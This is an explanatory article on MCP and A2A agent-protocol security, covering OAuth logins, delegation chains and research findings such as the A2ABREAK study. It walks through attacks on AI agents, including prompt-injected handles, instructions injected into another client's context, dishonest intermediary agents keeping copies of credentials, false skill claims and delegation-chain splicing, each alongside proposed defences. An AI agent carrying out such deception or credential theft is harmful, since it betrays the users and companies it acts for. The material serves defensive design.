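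The drawback is that the client can't check how the agent did the work. The procurement agent receives an approval but can't tell which rules the compliance agent applied, or whether it applied any. Because the partner team is free to change platforms, it could also replace a careful model with a cheaper one, and the procurement agent would go on accepting its approvals. The operator sets the version number on the card, so the number might not change when the model does. The "completed" status is also only the remote agent's own report.

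This matters less when the client can check the result without knowing the method. The assistant can confirm that the flights exist, the dates are right and the total is under 900 euros, but not that the agent compared several fares or didn't favour a hotel that pays commission. The background checks in Google's hiring example are even harder to verify, because "nothing found" looks the same whether an agent searched thoroughly or not at all.

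Some of this opacity existed before the link. Without the link, the employee emails the travel company and can't see its agent or its dealings with the hotel. But staff at the company read the agent's output before sending it on, and she can ring them to ask why they chose a flight. A travel company that keeps someone checking bookings after it links its agent would avoid much of the added risk.

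Developers can also recover some evidence through extensions, which add fields or rules that both sides agree to use. An example in the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* attaches sources to the claims in a research summary so the client can look them up. The remote agent still chooses which sources to list, so the client can't tell from them what else it read.

### Both protocols in one job

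The A2A project recommends MCP for tools and A2A for agents, and a single job often needs both. The Lisbon trip might use them like this:

| Step | Protocol | What the assistant sees |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant looks up free days | MCP | The call and its result |
| The assistant asks the travel company's agent for a trip | A2A | Its own request and the task's states |
| The travel company's agent searches for fares | Probably MCP | Nothing |
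| The travel company's agent asks the hotel's agent for a room | A2A | Nothing, unless the travel company's agent reports it |
| The travel company's agent returns the itinerary | A2A | The artifacts |
| The assistant adds the trip to the calendar | MCP | The call and its result |

The assistant's host can inspect and block both calendar calls. It can also block the request to the travel company, but it can't control what happens after that. The third row includes "probably" because A2A doesn't cover what an agent calls inside its own system, so the travel company's developers can connect their agent to the fare database however they like.

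Other protocols can be used in the same job. In Jones and Blount's restaurant example, the restaurant's agent reads the stock list through MCP and negotiates with suppliers through A2A. The Universal Commerce Protocol then structures the checkout, and the Agent Payments Protocol supplies proof that somebody authorised the purchase. These last two protocols attach to A2A as extensions.

#### When an agent looks like a tool

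The line between the protocols is less clear when a developer offers an agent as a tool. Jones and Blount write that an A2A skill could appear as an MCP tool if calling it is simple enough. The travel company might publish a tool called `book_trip` that takes a city, two dates and a budget and returns an itinerary. The same agent could be behind it, making the same choices and dealing with the same hotel.

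Developers already do something close to this inside their own programs. *Use an Agent as a Tool (A2A)*, a tutorial for the any-agent library, shows how to give one agent to another as a tool. In Microsoft's Agent Framework, developers call remote A2A agents with the same code as local ones and can swap one for the other without changing the rest of the program. This is convenient, but a reviewer may not notice that a call goes outside the company.

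The confusion can also go the other way, because an MCP server's operator can put a language model behind any tool. Jones and Blount draw the boundary by the kind of interaction, not the code behind the endpoint. That helps a developer choose a protocol, but it is less useful for judging the risk of a link, which depends a good deal on that code. The assistant's model receives only a tool's name, description and inputs, and `book_trip` looks much like `find_free_days`. If the employer lets the assistant call any tool on an approved server without asking, that permission may also cover sending her name and travel dates to a chain of agents that nobody at the company has reviewed.

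## How the two ends of a link prove who they are

Before the assistant could look up free days, someone had to connect it to the calendar server. The server's operator has to know whose calendar to open and whether the owner has agreed to let the assistant read it. The assistant has to verify that it has reached the calendar company and not an impostor.

An assistant verifies a remote server's identity through HTTPS, the encrypted form of HTTP. The server presents a certificate showing that it belongs to whoever controls the web address, though not that its operator is honest. Verifying the assistant's access is more complicated for the operator. MCP uses OAuth, a standard that lets a person give a program limited access to her account without giving it her password. The assistant then receives a token, a digital credential that it presents with every request.

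### Logging in to the calendar server

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) defines the login for remote servers. The login involves the client, the MCP server, and an authorization server, which checks who the user is and issues tokens. Either the calendar company or the employee's own company might run the authorization server. A local server instead reads its credentials from its environment, the settings a program receives when it starts.

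The assistant begins by sending a request without a token. The calendar server refuses it and points to a document:

```http
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer
  resource_metadata="https://calendar.example/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource",
  scope="calendar:read"
```

The document lists the authorization servers that the calendar server accepts. The client chooses one and fetches a second document from it, which gives the addresses for logging in and collecting tokens. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) points out that the client therefore never has to guess where to log in, and an attacker can't send it to the wrong place.

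These lookups also create a risk, because a malicious MCP server can put any address in the documents. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* gives the example of an internal address where cloud providers issue credentials to machines in their data centres. A client running in the cloud might fetch that page and leak its contents in an error message. Clients should therefore require HTTPS and block addresses on private networks.

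#### Identifying the client

Next the assistant gives the authorization server a client ID. In the method MCP now prefers, the ID is a web address such as `https://assistant.example/client.json`. The authorization server fetches the document at that address, which contains the client's name and its redirect addresses, where the server may send the user's browser after login.

The service must check that the redirect address in the request exactly matches one in the document. Otherwise an attacker could start a login under the assistant's name, give his own redirect address and collect the result.

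#### Consent and the authorization code

The assistant then opens the authorization server's login page in the employee's browser. She logs in and chooses whether to let the assistant read her calendar. If she agrees, the server sends the assistant a short-lived authorization code through her browser, and the assistant can exchange the code for a token.

Anyone who intercepts the code could try to redeem it before the client does. PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange) prevents this. Before opening the browser, the client generates a random string v and sends the authorization server only its hash, h = SHA-256(v). When the client later redeems the code, it sends v with it, and the server checks that SHA-256(v) = h. A thief who has the code and h cannot work out v. If the authorization server doesn't advertise support for PKCE, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026)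 requires the client to stop.

#### Checking who replied

PKCE doesn't stop a mix-up attack, in which the client sends a genuine code to the wrong service. Suppose the employee has also connected the assistant to a free currency converter, and an attacker runs the converter's authorization server.

1. She starts to log in to the converter, and the assistant sends her browser to the attacker's service.
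2. That service redirects the browser to the calendar company's authorization server, using the assistant's client ID.
3. She sees the familiar page about her calendar and approves it.
4. The calendar company's service sends a code to the assistant, which is still expecting a reply from the attacker's service.
5. The assistant sends the code and the PKCE secret to the attacker's service, and the attacker exchanges them for a token to her calendar.

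To prevent this, before opening the browser, the client must record which service should respond. The response should carry an `iss` value, which identifies the service that issued it. In the example, the assistant has recorded the attacker's service but receives the calendar company's `iss`, so it must discard the code.

Authorization servers "should" send `iss` but don't have to, which leaves a gap. If a response lacks `iss`, the client rejects it only if the server it recorded had advertised that it sends `iss`. Here the attacker runs that server and won't advertise this. The employee's safety therefore depends on the calendar company's server sending `iss`. The maintainers expect a future revision to require it.

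Mix-up attacks require a client that uses several authorization servers. This is normal for an MCP host, though Duende Software (2026) notes that it may sound unusual to developers. Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening* quotes the proposal for the `iss` check, which describes these attacks as more common where one client connects to many servers.

#### A token for one server

The client must include a `resource` parameter with the calendar server's address both when it requests the code and when it exchanges the code for a token. The authorization server can then issue a token whose audience, the service meant to accept it, is only the calendar server. On every request, the calendar server must check that the token is valid and that its audience is correct.

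Suppose the employer's authorization server issues tokens for both the calendar and the payroll system. If each checked only that a token was genuine and unexpired, someone who broke into the calendar server could take the employee's token and use it to open her payroll records. The audience check prevents this because the payroll system rejects tokens issued for the calendar. Dissanayaka, an architect at the identity software company WSO2, considers such audience confusion the most common exploit in production, but the article gives no count. Binding a token to an audience works only if the authorization server supports it. The client has to send `resource` either way, but a server that ignores the parameter may issue a token with no useful audience.

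A token also has a scope, the set of actions it permits. The employee has allowed the assistant only to read her calendar, so when it tries to add the Lisbon trip, the server should refuse with status 403 and name the missing permission. The client can then request a new token that covers both reading and writing, and the authorization server can ask her to approve it.

### Why a server must not pass the token on

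Suppose the calendar server uses a separate service to book meeting rooms. MCP requires the calendar server to obtain its own token for the room service. It forbids forwarding the employee's token, although that would be the easiest code to write.

Forwarding only works if the room service accepts tokens that an authorization server issued for a different service. It would then also accept them from anyone who had stolen one. Its logs would attribute the calendar server's requests to another identity, which makes an incident harder to investigate. Rate limits and other controls that depend on the caller's identity could also fail. With separate tokens, someone who breaks into the room service gets no token that works on the calendar server. The room service still has to identify whom the calendar server is acting for, which gets harder as the delegation chain grows.

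A server can also misuse its authority without forwarding a token. In a confused deputy attack, an outsider tricks a program into using access that someone else gave it. Model Context Protocol describes a version that affects proxies, MCP servers that give access to another company's service:

1. The proxy uses one fixed client ID with the other company's authorization server, whichever assistant is calling.
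2. The employee approves the proxy once, and the authorization server stores a cookie in her browser to remember this.
3. An attacker registers his own client with the proxy, including a redirect address that he controls, and sends her a link.
4. She clicks it. Her browser presents the cookie, so the authorization server skips the consent page and returns a code to the proxy.
5. The proxy issues a code of its own and sends it to the attacker's address. He exchanges it for a token and uses the service as her.

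The attack works because the user consented to the proxy but never approved the client it was serving. The proxy's operator must therefore ask for her consent to each client separately, before contacting the other company, and show her the client's name and redirect address.

### How the login rules developed

MCP took about twenty months to reach these rules. Early versions relied on default addresses for the login service. According to Descope (2025), the June 2025 revision replaced them with the document in which a server lists its authorization servers. The same revision made the `resource` parameter mandatory, as Tigera notes. In November 2025 the maintainers required the SHA-256 form of PKCE and introduced Client ID Metadata Documents, which identify a client by a web address.

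Model Context Protocol maintainers needed a new method because most assistants and servers have no prior relationship. Traditionally, a developer registers each client with each authorization server in advance. The maintainers rejected this as a general solution because it doesn't scale. It recreates the N × M problem, with registrations in place of connectors.

The first answer was dynamic client registration. The client sends its details to the authorization server, which immediately creates an ID for it. This needs no advance setup, but the service has to store a record for every client that registers. It also accepts the client's name and redirect address without verification, so anyone can register as "Example Assistant".

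Each developer publishes one metadata document that every authorization server can read. Parecki (2025), who co-edits the OAuth 2.1 draft, calls this a decentralised trust model based on DNS, the internet's domain name system. An authorization server that trusts `assistant.example` can trust the client described there. The server can also choose to accept clients only from certain domains.

The document identifies a product but not a particular running copy of it. Desktop programs often receive the authorization code at `localhost`, an address that means "this computer", so another program on the employee's laptop could present the assistant's public client ID and wait there for the code. The Model Context Protocol proposal acknowledges that the documents can't prevent this on their own. The authorization server must show the user the redirect address's hostname, and should add a warning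 if the client uses only `localhost`.

Staff at large employers had to approve every server one at a time. An extension called Enterprise-Managed Authorization, which *MCP Server Authentication in 2026* (Raj, 2026) dates to 18 June 2026, lets a company's own identity provider grant access to the servers the company has approved.

The revision of 28 July 2026 then made three changes:

- **Issuer validation.** Clients must compare `iss` with the expected service whenever it is present. The previous revision only encouraged this.
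- **Credentials bound to their issuer.** A client that stores an ID or secret from one authorization server must not use it with another. Otherwise an attacker who altered the calendar server's metadata could point the assistant to his own login service and collect the secret.
- **Dynamic registration deprecated.** It remains available for authorization servers that can't read metadata documents, but Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) puts it behind both alternatives.

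The second rule doesn't affect clients that use metadata documents, because their ID is a public address that works with any authorization server. All of these logins still depend on a person being available to approve them. The maintainers' roadmap of 22 August 2026 includes plans for a standard way for servers to recognise agents that run in the cloud with nobody watching.

### Did the stateless design move security work to developers?

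The July revision also removed sessions. In *The New MCP Specification*, Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri argue that building critical security boundaries is now "entirely up to the developers". They work for Akamai, which sells protection for such systems, and they wrote before the final version appeared. In *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, Kale (2026) makes a similar argument about handles, the identifiers now used to track things like a half-finished booking. Kale says that an attacker who can read or plant a handle through prompt injection (text that a model wrongly treats as an instruction) has a valid credential.

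For login itself, the argument is mostly wrong. As Alpic points out, the assistant and the login provider carry out the new checks on registration and issuers, so the developer of an MCP server has almost nothing new to do. The server still has to validate tokens, as it did before.

The argument is partly right about state. Suppose a travel server gives its bookings the handles `bk-1042`, `bk-1043` and so on. Anyone who has one can guess the next. The specification leaves it to the server's developer to choose random handles and store each one with the identity of the user who created it. If the server checks that identity against the token sent with each request, an attacker can't use a stolen handle, because the attacker's token belongs to a different user. The check also catches a planted handle, because the victim would be presenting a handle that belongs to the attacker. Kale's claim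 therefore holds only for a server that breaks the rule against treating a handle as proof of identity.

But this defence requires a login. A server without one has no user to store with the handle, so it can only check that the caller has the handle. The old session ID had the same weakness, and the maintainers already published guidance on session hijacking for the earlier version. The main difference is that the session ID travelled in an HTTP header that the model never read, while the handle is in the model's context, where prompt injection can more easily reach it.

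Developers also have to protect `requestState`, the string that a server sends to the client when it pauses to ask a question. One common way to detect tampering is to attach a keyed checksum:

t = HMAC(k, state, user, expiry time)

Only someone with the secret key k can compute t. When the string comes back, the server recomputes t and rejects the request if the two values differ. Including the user prevents another person from using the string, and including an expiry time limits how long it remains valid. The server may also need to record which strings it has accepted, or the same user could submit one twice.

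Developers don't have to write this code from scratch. The Agentic AI Foundation reports that version 2 of the mcp-use framework includes verified, tamper-protected request state.

The metadata that now accompanies each request needs similar care. Zavodchik and colleagues give the example of a caller who adds `"authenticated": true` to it. The protocol doesn't sign these fields, so the server has to take the user's identity from the token. But the revision also eliminates protocol-level session hijacking and stops servers from sending users unprompted questions. Developers have taken on some of the work of managing state, but "entirely" is too strong. The article describes possible attacks but gives no count of the servers vulnerable to them.

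### Logins and signed cards in A2A

MCP prescribes one login procedure for remote servers. A2A lets the remote agent's operator choose among several and list them in the Agent Card:

| Scheme | What the client agent presents |
|---|---|
| API key | A fixed secret string that the operator issued to it |
| HTTP authentication | A username and password, or a token, in a standard header |
| OAuth 2.0 | A token from an authorization server |
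| OpenID Connect | A token from a login service that also confirms identity |
| Mutual TLS | A certificate of its own, when it opens the connection |

The choice of authentication method affects what a thief can do with a stolen credential. An API key usually works until someone revokes it, and the operator can't tell a thief from the real client. An OAuth token can expire within minutes. With mutual TLS, the client proves that it holds a private key without sending the key, so someone who records the exchange can't use the recording to impersonate the client. But the certificate typically identifies the company or machine that runs the client agent, and doesn't show whether the employee asked for a trip.

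A client also needs to know that the card is genuine, because sending a good credential to the wrong agent gives that credential away. If the assistant fetches the travel company's card directly from the company's website, HTTPS shows which domain the card came from. If it gets a copy from a registry, HTTPS only shows that the copy came from the registry, so signatures are useful mainly in this case.

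The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* makes signatures optional and uses an existing format, JSON Web Signature. The travel company puts the card into a canonical form, with a fixed order of fields and fixed spacing, so that differences in layout don't affect the signature. It signs the result with a private key, then adds the signature and a key identifier to the card. The assistant removes the signature, rebuilds the canonical form and uses the matching public key to check the signature against it. If someone had changed the agent's address from `agent.travel.example` to another site, the check would fail.

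A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular private key signed exactly this content, but not who that holder is. The card can include a web address for the public key, but this doesn't help by itself, because a forger could sign a false card with his own private key, include the address of the matching public key, and pass the check.

The client therefore needs another reason to trust the key. The client's operator might have received the key when the two companies signed a contract, and stored it in a list of trusted keys. Or the client might accept a key only from a domain it already associates with the travel company, in which case its trust depends on the domain name again. A registry could also vouch for the key, but the client would then be trusting the registry. A2A doesn't specify which of these methods to use.

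An old card can pass the check even when the client uses the right key. Suppose the company replaces its agent in June but the registry still has the card from May. The May card will still pass unless the company has withdrawn the key or the client can check for a newer card.

### What public servers actually require

*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026), a scan of MCP servers by one independent researcher, provides the best recent data. Between 15 and 24 July 2026, Padilla gathered candidate addresses from eleven sources, including certificate logs, code repositories and MCP directories. Four rounds of scanning confirmed 640 distinct public servers. Of the 414 that went through the full set of tests, 380 (91.8%) had no OAuth.

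Padilla sometimes treats the 91.8% as the share of servers with no authentication, but it also includes servers that require an API key or a fixed token. In a separate count in the third round, 106 of 464 servers (about 23%) exposed tools without requiring any credential. Fixed tokens do not always add much protection, since some that Padilla reported to maintainers were predictable or even empty.

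The method also over-represents open servers. To confirm a server, the scanner sent an opening message without credentials and required a successful reply. A server that follows the MCP login from the first request would have returned status 401 instead, and Padilla excluded servers that returned authentication errors from testing. Suppose 600 of 1,000 servers require an OAuth login from the first request, and 370 of the other 400 have no OAuth. The scan would report that 92.5% lack OAuth, when the true share is 37%. Padilla mentions a larger survey by Zhou and colleagues, which checked authentication on 7,973 deployed servers and also found that most lacked OAuth, so Padilla is probably right that most servers lack it, even if the figure is too high.

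Some servers don't need OAuth. The specification makes authorization optional, and a server that searches public documentation may have nothing to protect except its operator's computing bill. An API key can be adequate for a service with a few known customers. Missing OAuth is more serious when a server exposes the employee's calendar or a shell tool, which lets the caller run commands on the server's machine. Across the 640 servers, Padilla counted 687 tools that advertised shell access with no authentication requirement. The count relies on names and descriptions such as `run_command`, and one server can offer many such tools. Some may run in a sandbox where they can do little harm. This is still the most worrying number in the study, because no operator should let strangers run commands on an important machine.

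The tests also led to 68 reportable vulnerabilities. In one, a document-search tool passed the caller's text directly into a database query, so a crafted search could return records it shouldn't. In another, a tool would fetch any web address, including the internal cloud address that issues credentials. Padilla inferred this from a delay of 11.9 seconds, compared with the normal 0.3, and didn't retrieve any credentials. Requiring a login would have reduced the number of people who could reach these flaws, but it wouldn't have fixed them. Padilla checked all 68 by hand, with no second reviewer. Outsiders can't yet examine most of them, because 49 were still under embargo when the paper appeared.

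Padilla blames the defaults more than individual developers. MCP began with local servers, where the operating system controls who can start a program, and remote access came later. A developer can put a server on the internet with one command but has to do extra work to add a login. Padilla recommends turning authentication on by default, so that developers would have to switch it off deliberately. The standard would then reduce risk, because one change to the common SDKs would reach thousands of servers.

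It is unclear how far these findings apply beyond the servers in the scan. Padilla cites an estimate of more than 21,000 public MCP endpoints from Censys, a company that scans the internet, while Kale cites a Censys count of 12,520 from about the same time. The 640 servers are between 3% and 5% of the total, depending on which figure is right, and many of them disappeared within days. The scan could not reach local servers, which Padilla thinks may be the majority, or servers inside company networks. A bank's internal servers, for example, might all use the bank's single sign-on, or they might have no login because their developers assumed the firewall would keep strangers out.

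## What authentication leaves unproven when agents delegate

Suppose every login on the Lisbon trip works. The travel company's agent has confirmed that it is dealing with the employee's assistant, and the hotel's agent has confirmed that it is dealing with the travel company's agent. Each agent has authenticated only its direct neighbour, so when the request for a room arrives, the hotel's agent can't tell who the employee is or whether she wants a room. The assistant can tell which company runs the travel company's agent, but not whether that agent can book a trip competently.

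A2A relies on the connection that carries its messages to establish identity. An early version of the specification, from Google, treats agents as "standard enterprise applications" and keeps identity information out of the messages themselves. This is enough for two parties, but if the travel company passes the assistant's request to a third party, the assistant's connection ends at the travel company and can't prove to the third party who made the original request.

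Intermediaries caused the same uncertainty before anyone linked agents. When the trip is booked without linked agents, the hotel's clerk gets an email from the travel company and doesn't check with the employee, so the hotel has no proof of the employee's wishes in that case either. The hotel relies on its dealings with the travel company, and the clerk can call if a request looks odd. The added risk of linking agents comes from removing the clerk and letting credentials and access to data move down the chain in seconds.

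### The confused deputy

The MCP proxy that gave an attacker a code for the employee's account was a confused deputy, a program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. The same thing can happen in a delegation chain without a forged link or stolen cookie.

Suppose the hotel's agent can open every reservation in the hotel's system because it serves all the guests. The travel company's agent asks for the details of reservation 5512, which belongs to a guest who did not book through the travel company. The hotel's agent checks that the caller is the travel company and that its own permissions allow it to read the reservation. Both checks pass, so it sends the travel company's agent the guest's name and dates.

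Stronger authentication of the caller would not have helped. The hotel's agent should allow an action only if the person behind the request may take it too:

allowed actions = (what the agent may do) ∩ (what the principal may do)

To compute this, it needs the principal's identity. DataRobot's *Delegation chains, the confused deputy, and the protocols you actually deploy* warns against agents that request a new token in their own name at each hop, because this removes the second term and leaves only each agent's own permissions. DataRobot sells software for running agents, but the reasoning doesn't depend on its products.

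Honest companies also have trouble when a request doesn't identify the user behind it. Eon, a cloud data platform, has an assistant that sends questions to specialist agents over A2A. In *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, Schifter (2026) writes that the right answer can depend on who is asking, because teams define an "active customer" differently and staff have access to different data. A2A had no standard place for the user's identity, so Eon's engineers put it in the context identifier, as `ADK/{app}/{user}/{session}`. The remote agent reads the name from the identifier and queries the data with that user's token.

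Schifter says this works because Eon owns both ends. If the remote agent accepted such identifiers from strangers, a caller could write in someone else's name. Eon still runs version 0.3 of the protocol, but version 1.0 has no field for the asker either.

### Attacks that break no rules

In *A2ABREAK*, Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) searched the whole A2A 1.0 specification for gaps like this one. They assumed that every party follows each "must" and "should" and switches on the optional safeguards, including signed Agent Cards. The attacker is a properly authenticated client, remote agent or intermediary that sends only valid messages. These assumptions exclude every attack that works because a developer skipped a recommended check.

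The researchers used language models to turn the specification into 929 short formal statements, 283 of which described how an exchange moves from one state to another. They used these to build a finite-state machine, a map of the situations an exchange can be in and the events that lead from one to the next. It has 37 states and 76 transitions and covers an exchange from discovery to the end of a task.

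A model then searched the map for attacks. A candidate counted as a weakness only if parties obeying the rules could follow its path through the map, the result violated a security goal in the specification, and the researchers confirmed that no existing rule, however weak, prevented it.

Five runs produced 17 candidates, and an automated check rejected one. The first three authors reviewed the other 16 by hand. They found one duplicate and four attacks that existing rules already prevented, which left 11 confirmed weaknesses out of 15 distinct candidates:

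| Stage | Weakness | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Unattested skills | An agent advertises skills it doesn't have |
| Discovery | Trust in signing keys | A valid card signature doesn't show whose key made it |
| Initiation | Contexts without owners | One client enters another client's conversation |
| Task execution | Streaming after revocation | A client keeps getting updates after it loses access |
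| Task execution | Results in pieces | The client can't confirm that the pieces are intact |
| Task execution | Simultaneous access | A task changes between the permission check and the action |
| Task execution | Unverified notification addresses | An agent sends notifications to an address the client doesn't control |
| Interruption | Growing permissions | An approval ends up granting too much access |
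| Interruption | Identity lost between hops | Nobody can tell who started a request or who needs the credential |
| Interruption | Circular delegation | Agents wait for one another forever |
| Interruption | No time limit on pauses | A paused task never ends |

The paper reports a precision of 73.3% (11 out of 15) and an F1 score of 84.6%. F1 combines precision P with recall R, the share of all real weaknesses that the method found:

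F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

With precision P = 11/15, the F1 score is 84.6% only if recall R = 1, which means that the method missed nothing. Nobody knows how many weaknesses A2A has, so the F1 score is uninformative. Earlier testing also suggests that the method can miss things. On a benchmark that two of the same researchers had helped create, covering 14 older protocols with known state machines, it recovered 104 of 108 states but only 210 of 297 transitions.

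The precision figure depends on the judgement of three reviewers who also designed the method. They removed five candidates that the automated check had passed, and outside reviewers might remove more.

They might disagree in particular about what counts as a missing rule. Lotfi and colleagues counted a gap as a weakness even when the specification vaguely left the matter to developers. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) describes A2A's lack of rules on what an approval covers as a deliberate boundary. AGNTCY is an open-source project that builds identity software for agents, so it has an interest in supplying what A2A leaves out. A developer can close some of these gaps without changing A2A, but a client has no standard way to check whether the developer has done so. Lotfi and colleagues tested no working agents, so their study does not estimate how many are vulnerable.

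#### Contexts without owners

A remote agent may use earlier tasks in a context to answer later ones. Suppose a rival firm also has an account with the travel company. The rival's client logs in normally and sends a new request with the context identifier `ctx-lisbon` and no task identifier. The specification lets a client start a new task in an existing context this way. If the travel company's agent doesn't check who owns the context, it may answer the rival using the employee's budget and travel dates.

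The rival can also add text, such as an instruction to send all future bookings to a particular hotel. The agent would then have this instruction in its history when the employee's assistant returns to ask for an extra night.

The attacker has to know the identifier, which Microsoft (2026) describes as a string that the remote agent generates and the client repeats. Nobody could guess a long, random identifier, but one built from the names of an app, a user and a session, like Eon's, would be easier to guess, though Eon's agents mostly talk to each other.

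It is unclear whether the specification allows this attack. Lotfi and colleagues argue that its access rules cover tasks but not contexts. AGNTCY reads the same section as requiring a check on every A2A operation, in which case the agent should already refuse the rival's message. Either way, the section needs rewriting because careful readers disagree about what it means. The proposed fix is for the agent to record who created each context and reject everyone else unless the owner has shared it. This requires one stored field and one check, and an operator could add both today.

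#### Identity lost between hops

The second weakness concerns approvals. Suppose the hotel's agent needs a credential before it can hold a non-refundable room, and its request passes up the chain to the employee. The request she receives has no standard field that identifies the hotel's agent or shows how many agents are involved. Task and context identifiers don't provide this information either, because each pair of agents has its own.

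The user sees what looks like a request from her own assistant. If the travel company's agent is malicious, there may be no hotel involved. The service that issues the credential also gets no record of who began the chain of delegation or which agent needs access.

Under the specification, agents must protect credentials and should send them directly to the agent that requested them. Lotfi and colleagues point out that an assistant can't send a credential directly if nothing identifies the requesting agent. A dishonest intermediary can accept the credential on the hotel's behalf, pass it on so that the booking succeeds, and keep a copy.

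#### Skills that nobody has checked

An Agent Card's skill descriptions are the operator's own claims, and a signature on the card confirms only who published them. Suppose an agent advertises "visa applications for business travel", and the assistant sends it a scan of the employee's passport. The agent keeps the scan and returns a convincing but useless form. This breaks no A2A rule and produces no error.

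Without linked agents, a website making the same claim could still fool the employee. But at Eon, Schifter reports, the software turns each card into a tool description, so the assistant decides when to use a remote agent based on how that agent describes itself. An administrator must add the agent first, which is a sensible safeguard for any company that lets its assistant choose.

#### Formal checks and the maintainers' reply

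The researchers checked these three weaknesses with formal models, using Alloy for context ownership and skill claims and TLA+ for identity across hops. These tools search a simplified version of a system for any sequence of events that breaks a stated rule. Each model included A2A's existing protections, and the tools still found such a sequence. The rule held in each model after the researchers added the proposed repair.

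This is good evidence that the reasoning is consistent, although the same researchers wrote the models and chose what to leave out. The only evidence for the other eight weaknesses is the manual review.

Lotfi and colleagues reported context injection and identity loss, which they consider the most severe, to A2A's maintainers. The protocol's technical steering committee replied and is working with them on the specification, but the paper doesn't say which changes the committee has accepted. A working draft that AGNTCY quotes says that a pause for authorization does not by itself authorize anything, and that an approval shouldn't be assumed to cover later messages. But the draft lets the agent's developer, the credential's issuer or an extension define what an approval means.

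### Carrying the employee's authority to the hotel

Lotfi and colleagues propose to repair identity loss with a signed token that records the chain. An existing standard, Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, supplies the basic mechanism. The travel company's agent sends an authorization server the token it received, along with proof of its own identity, and asks for a new token to use with the hotel. The main contents might be:

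```json
{
  "sub": "employee@example.com",
  "aud": "https://agent.hotel.example",
  "act": {
    "sub": "travel-company-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "assistant" }
  }
}
```

The top-level `sub` field identifies the employee, and `aud` restricts the token to the hotel's agent. The outer `act` field identifies the agent currently acting, and the inner one identifies the agent before it. The hotel's agent can now apply the employee's permissions as well as its own, which removes the most obvious source of confusion.

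The hotel has to trust whoever issued the token, which is easy when one company owns every agent. But a hotel that takes guests from thousands of employers would need a reason to trust thousands of authorization servers, or a smaller number of intermediaries that vouch for them.

#### A chain that never happened

A genuine signature doesn't guarantee that the recorded chain is true. *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, an unsigned note from February 2026, describes how a dishonest agent could combine tokens from separate jobs. Suppose the travel company's agent holds the employee's token and a car hire agent's credential obtained from another customer's booking, and submits both to the authorization server. The server verifies that each is genuine and issues a token that records the car hire agent as acting for the employee, who never asked for a car.

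Under the standard, services must base access only on the principal and the current actor, and treat earlier actors as "informational only". That rule doesn't prevent this attack, because the car hire agent appears as the current actor. The attacker benefits whenever a service would give the car hire agent access that it would refuse the travel company.

An authorization server can block the exchange if the employee's token lists the agents allowed to act for her, but this fails if the dishonest agent is on the list. The note, prepared with two AI models, describes no test on a working server. It cites a 2025 flaw in Microsoft Entra ID, in which a service accepted similar tokens without checking which customer they came from. That flaw was different, but it makes careless handling of such tokens more plausible.

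#### Signing each hop

*Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding a signed record each time one agent delegates to another. The record lists the delegating agent, the receiving agent and the time, and can include the limits that applied. The authorization server signs the record, and the delegating agent can sign it too, so that neither the server nor that agent can later invent or deny the delegation alone.

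On the Lisbon trip, one record would show that the assistant delegated to the travel company's agent, and another that the travel company's agent delegated to the hotel's. An auditor could use them to find the delegation where something changed. But if the travel company's agent were dishonest, it could sign a record bringing in the car hire agent as easily as an honest agent could. The signature would show who made the delegation but not whether the employee would have agreed to it.

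The draft therefore lets the authorization server pause and prompt her, for example when a new agent joins the chain or when work moves to another company. She would then learn about the hotel's agent before it received her name. But if she gets a prompt for every subcontractor, she will probably stop reading them, and arranging the trip will take about as long as it did by email.

#### Permissions that shrink

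The proposal also requires each hop to pass on the same permissions or fewer. If S₀ is what the employee allows, S₁ what the assistant gives the travel company and S₂ what the travel company gives the hotel, then

S₀ ⊇ S₁ ⊇ S₂

A traveler might let her AI assistant read her calendar and spend up to 900 euros. The travel company receives permission to spend up to that limit but no access to her calendar, and the hotel receives a token that only permits booking one room for up to 250 euros. The hotel's agent can't open her calendar with that token, whatever its model outputs.

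Preventing agents from passing on more permission than they have doesn't cap the combined total. The travel company's agent could give a hotel and an airline a limit of 900 euros each. Neither limit exceeds the agent's own, but together they come to 1,800 euros, so somebody still has to keep a running total. The current draft covers only chains in a straight line and leaves branching arrangements to future extensions.

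Narrowing permissions also requires someone to express them in a form a computer can compare, which is easy for "one room, 250 euros" but hard for "somewhere quiet near the client's office".

#### Binding a token to its sender

A token restricted to the hotel can still be stolen and used at the hotel. To prevent this, the authorization server can put a fingerprint of the sender's public key in the token. The sender must then prove with each request that it holds the matching private key. Lotfi and colleagues recommend this for credentials that pass through a chain. If the issuer ties the room credential to the hotel agent's key, the travel company's agent can carry it but can't use it.

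The hotel's agent has to create a key and keep it safe, and every service it calls has to check the agent's proof that it holds the key. A stolen token works at any service that skips the check. Binding the token to the key also doesn't stop the hotel's agent from misusing its own token, because the agent has the key.

#### Binding an approval to a task

AGNTCY proposes tying each approval to one A2A task, one action and one resource. In its example, an engineer asks an agent to find out why an online checkout has slowed down. That agent hands the problem to a specialist agent, which requests permission to restart the payments service. The engineer would see both her original request and the exact action, and her approval would cover only that restart. AGNTCY has published a sample token for this kind of approval but doesn't issue such tokens yet.

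An agent that receives an A2A request also has trouble enforcing limits on it, because the message has no field for the skill or operation the client wants. AGNTCY suggests an extension in which the client declares the operation in advance. The travel company's agent might declare "book a room", and the hotel's agent could then reject a request to read other guests' reservations. The declaration can only narrow the caller's permissions, since otherwise a caller could grant itself new ones by declaring them.

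### Who vouches for a skill

The usual proposal to address false skill claims is certification by independent third parties. Lotfi and colleagues propose that an outside body sign a statement covering a skill, the agent's identity and key, and a validity period. A client would accept statements only from bodies its operator had already chosen to trust, and would need a valid one before delegating a sensitive task. DSR Corporation's *OID4VC in Agent2Agent protocol* describes an A2A extension that could carry such evidence by letting an agent request credentials from independent issuers during a task.

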